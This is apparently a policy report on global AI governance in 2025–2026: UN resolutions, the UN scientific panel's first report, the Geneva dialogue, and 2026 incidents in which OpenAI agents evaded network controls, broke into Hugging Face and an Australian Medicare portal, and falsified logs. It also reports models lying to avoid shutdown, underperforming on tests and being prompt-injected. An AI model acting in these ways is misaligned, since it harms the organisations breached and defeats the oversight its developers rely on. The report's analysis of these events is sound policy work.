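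The Forum is now permanent, which makes it more secure than the UN's new AI panel and dialogue. Neither of those has a dedicated budget, and the Assembly "may" decide in 2027 whether their terms of reference should continue. If they lapsed, the Forum could take up questions about advanced AI because its remit includes emerging issues, but it has no scientific staff to assess evidence.

Governments were cautious about how closely to tie WSIS to the Compact. A draft of 3 December (United Nations, 2025) opened by "reaffirming" the Compact, but the adopted preamble only welcomes the holding of the summit where governments agreed to it. This fits the South Centre's observation that governments soon became reluctant to repeat the Compact's language.

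The practical links are stronger. Governments asked the UN Group on the Information Society, which brings together agencies working on digital issues, for a joint plan in 2026 to implement both texts without duplication. The agencies responsible for particular WSIS topics must also produce plans in 2027 that connect their work to the Compact's commitments and may include targets and indicators. These plans are another chance to add a measure for the Compact's loose promise on AI oversight, although governments did not ask for one on AI specifically. Governments also encouraged using the Compact's 2027 review to examine how well the two processes fit together. The next full review of WSIS is in 2035.

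### How the two resolutions answer the coverage questions

| | Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Resolution 80/173, WSIS+20 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | AI in general, but not military AI; no mention of systems before release | Digital technology, including AI, from conception to use |
| **Risks named** | "Risks" in general, but no severe risk by name | Risks "not yet fully known", but no severe AI risk by name |
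| **Who is obliged** | The Secretary-General, the panel and the co-chairs | Governments, politically, and UN bodies; a call on companies to respect human rights |
| **What they must do** | Yearly report, yearly dialogue and consultations in 2027 | Map AI training, create a fellowship and make the Forum permanent; general promises on safeguards |
| **Who checks** | The Assembly may reconsider both bodies in 2027; nobody checks developers | UN progress reports every two years and a review in 2035; nobody checks developers |

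Resolution 79/325 fixes numbers, places and years, which is unusually precise for a UN text on AI. It is this precise because nearly all its instructions are for the UN's own officials and experts. The Assembly did not ask the governments with authority over AI developers, chiefly the United States and China, to use that authority.

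## 2026: the UN panel's first report and the Geneva dialogue

The UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue, which governments created in August 2025, both started work in 2026. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, and the first dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. The panel warned that people could lose control of AI systems, a danger that governments had left out of the Global Digital Compact and both resolutions they adopted in 2025. After the dialogue, its co-chairs listed four points on which views were converging, and loss of control was not among them.

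### How the UN chose the panel

The ITU, UNESCO and ODET reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, after which Secretary-General António Guterres sent a list of 40 names to the General Assembly. The Assembly, which had created the panel without a vote, approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. European governments, China, Russia and many developing countries voted in favour. The other 72 member states did not vote, so the result is weaker evidence of worldwide support than the margin suggests.

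Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the panel despite US opposition. Like all the members, they serve in a personal capacity. China and Germany also have two members each, and the other 34 come from 34 different countries, eight of them in Africa. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

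The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists each member's country but not their employer, so it does not show which four members, by Oweke's count, work for large American technology companies.

### A report in three months

The panel first met in March. Its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and Ressa told reporters on 1 July that they had written the report "in about a month and a half", with data that ended in May (United Nations transcript).

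The panel synthesised existing research, as the Assembly had instructed, and ran no tests of its own. It cited 386 sources across seven subjects, from AI science to child safety. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads ODET, said in a press release from the United Nations (2026) that the report's findings on inequality were "independently verified". That overstates what a panel can do by reading other people's studies. The panel describes the report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests much of that consultation had yet to happen.

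The haste shows in two small errors. According to the executive summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60 per cent, covers only the United States and is compared with 1940. The panel also puts the rise in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser at 1,000 per cent, when its own numbers imply at least 1,300 per cent. Neither error affects a finding about safety, but outside reviewers would probably have caught both.

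Ressa described the report as "the minimum we all agree on". She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, which pushed members toward the centre and away from the most alarming claims. The report's disclaimer is more cautious, describing a "broad consensus" in which no member is expected to endorse every point.

### What the panel found about advanced AI

The panel's first finding, based partly on test scores, is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them.

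| Test | What it measures | Earlier best score | Latest best score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | 2,500 expert questions designed to be hard for AI | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| **GPQA Diamond** | Scientific reasoning at PhD level | 36% (2023) | About 95% |
| **FrontierMath** | Mathematical reasoning | 19% (January 2025) | 88% (2026) |
| **CyberGym** | Reproducing known software flaws | 22.6% (a year earlier) | 83.1% (2026) |

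Such scores can exaggerate what a model can do in practice. The panel notes that models may have memorised published answers during training, and that a test becomes useless for comparing the best models once they all score close to 100 per cent.

Another measure, from METR, is the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own, based on how long the work would take a human expert. According to the panel's chart, this length used to double every 6.6 months and has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. At the faster rate, agents would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in about 14 months. The tasks are mostly in software and research, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of work.

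AI systems also increasingly help build their successors. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but do less well on eight-hour tasks. The panel adds that developers "reportedly" use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. It warns that this could speed up progress and make loss of control more likely. Bengio told reporters that some people in AI companies expected a sharp acceleration within 18 months to two years, but that he was agnostic.

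#### Deception and loss of control

The panel reports that AI systems have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. It also cites research showing that models may recognise when someone is testing them and can deliberately perform worse. If a model could do both, it might hide a dangerous ability during a safety test and use it after release. The test results would reassure the developer but be a poor guide to how the model would behave with customers.

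This evidence shows that deception can happen, but not how often. Much of it comes from laboratories, where researchers may set up a situation that makes deception likely, and the panel gives no rates. The panel's main passage on deception cites work from 2024 and 2025, which is older than the models behind its latest test scores. The panel suitably limits its conclusion to saying that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

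#### Cyberattacks

The cybersecurity evidence is more concrete. In April 2026, Anthropic and major technology and financial institutions began using advanced models to look for flaws in widely used software. A model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Firefox's developers, who had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, fixed 423 in April 2026.

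Much of this information comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its model as powerful. The Firefox figures are somewhat more independent because they come from Mozilla, which makes the browser. The panel points out that the ability to find flaws helps both people who repair software and people who attack it.

AI agents are also targets. In one study, attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands by hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents read. The highest success rate was 84 per cent.

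#### Safeguards

Leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds. The panel notes that each company sets its own thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel compares this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which are normally assessed independently.

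Some of the better methods need more access than outsiders have. For example, a monitoring program trained on a model's internal activity can help predict whether the model is being honest, but independent evaluators can build one for a closed model only if the developer gives them deep access.

Two other findings bear directly on the Compact. Governments promised in the Compact to spread open AI models by 2030, but the panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of such models as "almost none", because users can remove the safeguards after downloading them. It rates closed models as better protected, but still not well enough. Governments also promised "robust human oversight" without defining it. The panel finds that oversight is still not a measurable requirement, and that putting a person at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome.

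#### Concentration

The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent and the rest of the world has 10 per cent. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 "notable" models, those in China produced 35 and those elsewhere produced 13, and 91 per cent of all notable models came from private firms. These counts cover known clusters and a broad class of models, so they only roughly indicate who can build the most advanced systems.

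The supply chain is even more concentrated. At each of three stages, one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market: ASML for the machines that make the most advanced chips, TSMC for producing the chips and NVIDIA for designing them. Most governments therefore depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

### What the panel could not answer

The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The most important for advanced AI is biological and chemical misuse. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but the panel says that the size of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic are poorly understood.

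Another gap concerns whether governance works. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that few include a way to measure whether they work, so it cannot tell a government which of them would make an advanced model safer. The remaining gaps concern productivity, jobs, the environment, the supply chain and AI's effects on individuals and society.

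The panel also left out military AI, as the Assembly had instructed. It interprets this limit as also excluding chemical and biological misuse in the military domain, so it can examine how AI would help a terrorist group but not how it would help an army's weapons programme.

The panel's first full report is due in 2027. Before then, the panel plans to publish thematic briefs on pressing issues. It says likely subjects include the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in areas such as space, courts and financial markets. The list does not include loss of control or cyberattack, although the panel says it is not exhaustive. Governments can give the panel new tasks, so they could ask for a brief on control of advanced AI.

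### Disputes about independence

The United States objected more to the UN's role than to any particular scientist. Parts of the report give that objection some support. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale", calls a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, and says the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund for AI "may help". All three statements favour the organisation that set up the panel, and none is a scientific finding.

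UN staff were also involved in writing the report. ODET coordinates the secretariat, and the nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies including the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office, some of which run AI programmes. The panel says it had full discretion over the content. Its editing and drafting staff reported to the panel on the text, and each member has formally promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

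The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. The rules would have allowed an AI company to contribute, but none is listed, so the funding looks less troubling than it might have.

Several of the panel's central statements, including its account of how developers control safety information, cite the International AI Safety Report. Since Bengio leads both the panel and that report, governments should not treat the two as separate confirmations of the same finding.

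Journalists at the launch made the opposite complaint, that the panel was too timid. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, when, he said, the US government had just restored access to two models it had withdrawn. An AFP reporter said climate scientists had spent decades explaining their findings to governments and "it didn't work".

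Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized". He cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example of what happens when facts and preferences mix. He said the Global Dialogue should decide on policy, and scientists who wanted to campaign could do so elsewhere.

This is a good defence of the division of labour, but the panel does not always keep to it. For example, it writes that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, which is effectively a recommendation. The defence also depends on the dialogue turning evidence into decisions, which it has no power to do.

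### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They organised it around four themes, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI's opportunities and its effects on society, culture and the economy;
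- differences between countries in access to AI and the capacity to use it;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gave the panel an hour to present its report on the first morning. Ministers and other officials then had two hours for statements, and companies, civil society and other stakeholders had one hour. The first two themes ran at the same time that afternoon, so a delegation with one expert had to choose between them. The next morning's session on safe AI lasted nearly three hours.

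The format encouraged prepared statements. Delegates signed up in advance to comment in the thematic sessions, and so many governments registered for the main plenary that their speeches continued on the second afternoon. Delegates had no text to negotiate. The co-chairs wrote a summary themselves, drawing on what delegates said.

According to the co-chairs' figures in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations represented. Other counts differ widely. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, mention over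 2,000 stakeholders, which may leave out government delegates. G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 1* counts only 93 countries. On the co-chairs' figures, almost six times as many countries attended as had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

### What the consultation can and cannot show

The co-chairs had consulted since January, and their call for written submissions, which closed on 30 April, drew more than 1,500. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The question that respondents answered does not support the strong conclusion that governments want access to AI while everyone else worries about its dangers, although the results seem to fit that familiar view.

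The form, reproduced in an OECD submission (2026), listed the themes from the Assembly's resolution and asked respondents to select up to four that reflected "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Respondents did not rank their choices, so the published ranking presumably reflects how many respondents in each group selected each theme.

Small differences could then change which theme came first. If 100 governments had answered, and 90 had ticked capacity-building and 85 safety, capacity-building would rank first even though the great majority had also chosen safety. Without the totals, nobody can tell whether the real gap was this small.

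A ministry that runs training programmes might choose capacity-building because it can act there, even if its minister worries more about cyberattacks. The safety option, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", could mean anything from a reliable medical chatbot to controlling the most advanced models, so choosing it does not necessarily show support for rules on advanced AI.

The respondents were not a random sample either. Anyone could respond, and organisations that already work on AI policy had the most reason to. According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share. That is a welcome change from the early AI summits, but it does not make the answers representative of those continents or of civil society. Governments were probably a small minority, since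 one submission from each of the 193 UN members would have made up only about an eighth of the total.

The same problem affects the consultation's supposed point of consensus. More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, called for the process to continue after July, but people who answer a UN consultation are more likely than others to want further consultation.

The submissions are better evidence of what particular groups wanted. For example, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked that industry take part "on equal footing with governments". The format did not go that far, since governments had twice as much plenary time on the first morning and their co-chairs wrote the summary. The consultation also shows that safety had support well beyond the governments invited to Bletchley and Seoul, including outside rich countries. A government could therefore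 not credibly cite a lack of such support as a reason to leave safety off the agenda.

### From the speeches to four points

Guterres opened the meeting by calling for far-reaching, worldwide controls on AI, according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The G20 Interfaith Forum lists four priorities from his speech: common safety standards, red lines to protect human rights, help for developing countries, and openness about AI's environmental effects. He also urged a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, although the Assembly had limited the dialogue to the non-military domain. He told delegates that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, which illustrates how hard it is to keep military uses out of a discussion of general-purpose technology.

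Tammsaar's call for common standards went further than anything governments had promised at the UN. In the Compact, they had agreed only to share best practices, after removing a commitment to compatible safety standards from the draft. He also called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight", and hoped the meeting would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945.

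Other speakers supported parts of this agenda. On the second afternoon, a panellist who works with AI companies said that testing should be standardised worldwide but that rules for using AI should vary by industry and country. She also warned that governance could be out of date before it was finalised. The next speaker, Jason from the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology sector, proposed international human rights law as the common framework and recommended learning from 20 years of internet governance (transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*).

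The co-chairs later identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. They concern AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. They refer to AI's "risks" only in general terms. They do not mention common safety standards, red lines, advanced AI or outside checks on developers, and they include none of the panel's warnings about deception, cyberattack or loss of control.

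This is partly because the co-chairs were looking for agreement, and a subject on which even a few governments disagreed would not qualify. Their list therefore does not show that delegates ignored advanced AI, or that most of them opposed safety standards. But the co-chairs did include children's safety, another subject in the panel's report, so they could list a specific danger when they thought enough participants agreed on it.

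### Where governments stood

In September 2025, before the meeting, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The US vote against the panel's members five months later was consistent with that position. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has any control over AI, so the American objection is best understood as a refusal to let the UN move towards such control.

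China's public position was nearly the opposite. At the dialogue's launch in New York, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the resolution a significant step forward in global AI governance (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). China gives up little by supporting the UN process, which places no duties on Chinese developers.

The EU and its members backed the process with money as well as votes. Two EU countries, Germany and Spain, are among the panel's three government donors. In Geneva, the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that AI could develop "perhaps faster than any of us realize" and that keeping up required international cooperation. The EU already has binding rules for the most capable models, so it has reason to want other countries to adopt similar rules.

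Developing countries cared most about having a voice and the means to use it. López told reporters in Geneva that many governments had been "eager to finally have a say" in AI governance (transcript in United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). He recalled that when Bengio and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, governments asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and their own sovereignty. These questions are also relevant to safety, because the panel found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English.

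### Who was supposed to act

The South Centre (2026) told the meeting that governments needed to carry out existing commitments, "backed by financing & measurable progress". The four points of convergence do not meet that standard, mainly because they rarely specify who should do what.

| Subject | What the co-chairs call for | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Opportunities** | Weigh them against risks and build capacity | Not specified |
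| **Divides between countries** | Investment, training and access to technology | Not specified |
| **Rights and children** | Consider them throughout the AI life cycle | Not specified |
| **Cooperation** | Seek compatible approaches and coherence among initiatives | No duty for governments or companies; the UN offers a place to meet |

A rich government can agree that investment is "essential" without offering any, and a developer can agree that someone must consider human rights without changing how it tests a model. Civil society groups were sometimes more direct. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says they called on UN member states to commit to broad capacity-building. But on AI's environmental effects, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* says the groups asked only for "serious commitments from multiple stakeholders".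 That request also leaves open who should go first.

The clearest follow-up in Geneva was the mapping of the UN's AI training, a task that governments had given to a specific body in the WSIS review. On the second afternoon, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI presented an online directory with a page where governments can look for training and fellowships. Officials had counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies and found that software tools and research papers far outnumbered training. Only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body. Governments had made training their first priority, so the result was useful but rather awkward for the UN agencies that reported it.

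## 2026: the AI agent incidents and the rules that applied

In June and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. One agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Several hundred others attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for researchers. No international AI text required OpenAI to tell anyone. The Australian government learned of the June breach of the Medicare portal only in September, when its staff read an email that had arrived a day and a half earlier.

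### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

OpenAI was using agents with reduced safeguards to test how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI traced the incident mainly to a research model it used only internally. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

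The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed what happened next from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and so learned that its agents were behind the attack. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

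Both companies disclosed the incidents voluntarily. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, so a company whose software breaks into someone else's system often has no duty under them to report it.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The independent groups METR and Redwood Research later published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so most of the earlier signs fell outside their study.

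On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's national cyber agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face case and the risks of AI agents. The agency did not know that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

### How Australia found out

An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

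| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| **11 September** | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| **15 September** | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
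| **About 19 September** | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence that its model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered to brief the agency. The tabled messages show that government staff later worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

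OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

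OpenAI had no clear duty under Australian law to report the incident. The data breach scheme applies to personal information, which the agent apparently did not reach, and it would have required Services Australia, not OpenAI, to report. Criminal law is also hard to apply. The main federal offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the access at the time. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the law firm Sparke Helmore, calls such incidents a new category of cyber risk. In October the government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

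### Duties to notify, investigate and repair

Among the AI texts, the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code and the Council of Europe's treaty, which was not yet in force, come closest to a rule on notification, but neither sets a deadline. The Seoul commitments, which OpenAI signed, do not mention telling victims, and the Compact does not cover incident reporting.

UN members have also endorsed voluntary norms on cybersecurity. Under one from 2015, a government should respond when another asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure. Australia had not noticed the breach, so it could not have asked for help.

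The Convention on Cybercrime, a binding treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, might have helped with the investigation, although its drafters did not have AI in mind. Australia and the United States are both parties. Parties must make intentional unauthorised access a crime, help one another investigate, and maintain a 24-hour contact point, so Australia could have asked the United States for help in obtaining evidence from OpenAI. Because the convention deals with crimes, however, its usefulness depends on the same unsettled question of intent. It also does not require anyone to report a breach to the country affected.

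Services Australia secured its own portal, and no multilateral AI text required OpenAI to repair the damage or pay for it. Under general international law, a state owes reparation for its own wrongful acts, and a private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's.

### The laws and bodies that could act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice that accompanies the Act, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows that its model was involved. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August.

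This duty may not have applied. The Act covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to a model it had not released. The Act also defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and copying unpublished health statistics may not qualify. Even if the duty did apply, OpenAI would have reported to Brussels, and the Act gives Australia no right to see the report.

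California's SB 53 fits these cases better in one respect, because it covers internal models. Large AI developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definitions of such an incident require physical harm or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face case might qualify, but the Medicare breach probably would not. New York's RAISE Act will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, but not until January 2027.

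President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the order rules out mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing. Because this access comes just before release, the government could easily miss an accident during earlier research.

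| Law or body | Power or duty | Effect in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Multilateral AI texts** | No binding duty to notify, investigate or repair | None |
| **EU AI Act** | Report serious incidents to the AI Office | Uncertain: unreleased model, limited harm |
| **California's SB 53** | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Possibly applied to Hugging Face; probably not to Medicare |
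| **New York's RAISE Act** | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| **Australian inquiries** | Question companies and publish documents | Drew out an apology and a detailed timeline |
| **METR and Redwood Research** | Whatever access OpenAI grants | Analysed one week of the Hugging Face case |
| **Companies' own pauses** | Voluntary | Reduced the chance of new incidents while they lasted |

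OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In late September, after an agent in training got past another network restriction, the company said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into other organisations' systems, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses slowed companies that were competing with each other, but each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart.

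The Australian inquiry probably achieved the most. Kwon told it that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately in future and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI also said it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which the Australian government was considering. By December the government had set up a taskforce, and it planned AI safety legislation for 2027.

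### Where governments took the matter

Governments discussed advanced AI in several places during the second half of 2026. The table also includes the G7 summit in June, just before the breaches.

| Forum or agreement | Who takes part | Legal force | What it says about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G7 summit at Évian**, 15–17 June | G7 leaders; five partner countries and AI executives as guests | Political declarations | Leaders discussed incident sharing; AI commitments focused on children |
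| **World AI Cooperation Organization**, July | 29 signatory countries | An agreement between states to found an organisation | Cooperation on innovation |
| **Security Council briefing**, 23 September | 15 member states; company heads and scientists as speakers | None, as a discussion | Speakers warned of loss of control and biological weapons |
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel**, September | Two governments | Political understanding | Alerts about serious AI incidents, with no published threshold |
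| **White House accord**, 29 September | President Trump and six companies | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors |

#### Évian and Shanghai

The Évian summit ended on 17 June, and the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, American time. At the summit, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral joined the leaders for a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues report that the discussions covered incident sharing, but that the most detailed AI commitments concerned measures for children, such as chatbots that adapt their language to a user's age.

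China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Asia Times (2026) reports 28 partners, mainly from the global South, presumably leaving out China. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. A separate Chinese action plan released there lists "security governance" among its eight areas. An agreement that founds an international organisation is normally a treaty, so it can bind its members, but usually on matters such as budgets and voting. The signing came days after the Hugging Face attack, too soon to be a response to it.

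The organisation could eventually give developing countries a place to agree on common practices for incidents. It could also lead blocs of countries to handle the subject separately. At a summit in Washington in June, the United States and 34 other countries had signed their own statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

#### The Security Council

In September, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council what he had learned from the breach. He asked for stronger international standards on "monitoring and disclosing incidents", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also warned against fear-based accounts of AI and said his company had used AI to defend itself.

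Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed international mechanisms for reporting serious incidents, common standards for testing models and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In response, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and France called for an international framework. Michael Kratsios repeated American opposition to a global regulator and urged governments to build their own expertise and share best practices.

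Unlike the General Assembly's AI bodies, the Security Council can make decisions that bind all UN members, and it can address military AI. It could in principle order governments to make their developers report serious incidents. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, and the day before the briefing Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The briefing followed earlier meetings in 2023 and 2024.

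#### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China, the two governments with the most influence over advanced AI, met in Switzerland in 2024. American officials wanted to discuss runaway AI, but their Chinese counterparts considered the danger almost theoretical and preferred to discuss export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in spring 2026, when the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

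After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements match closely but use different terms for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council as saying "AI". American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only the most advanced systems.

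In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange on testing would cover the period before release, which UN texts mostly treat in general terms. But a week later there was still no public information on who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

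Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese state news agency's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from September, when he had resisted new guardrails. He did not say what the joint guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

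Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country would be likely to trigger a notification. An incident like the Medicare breach could therefore qualify if it happened in China, but Australia is not part of the arrangement.

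#### The White House accord

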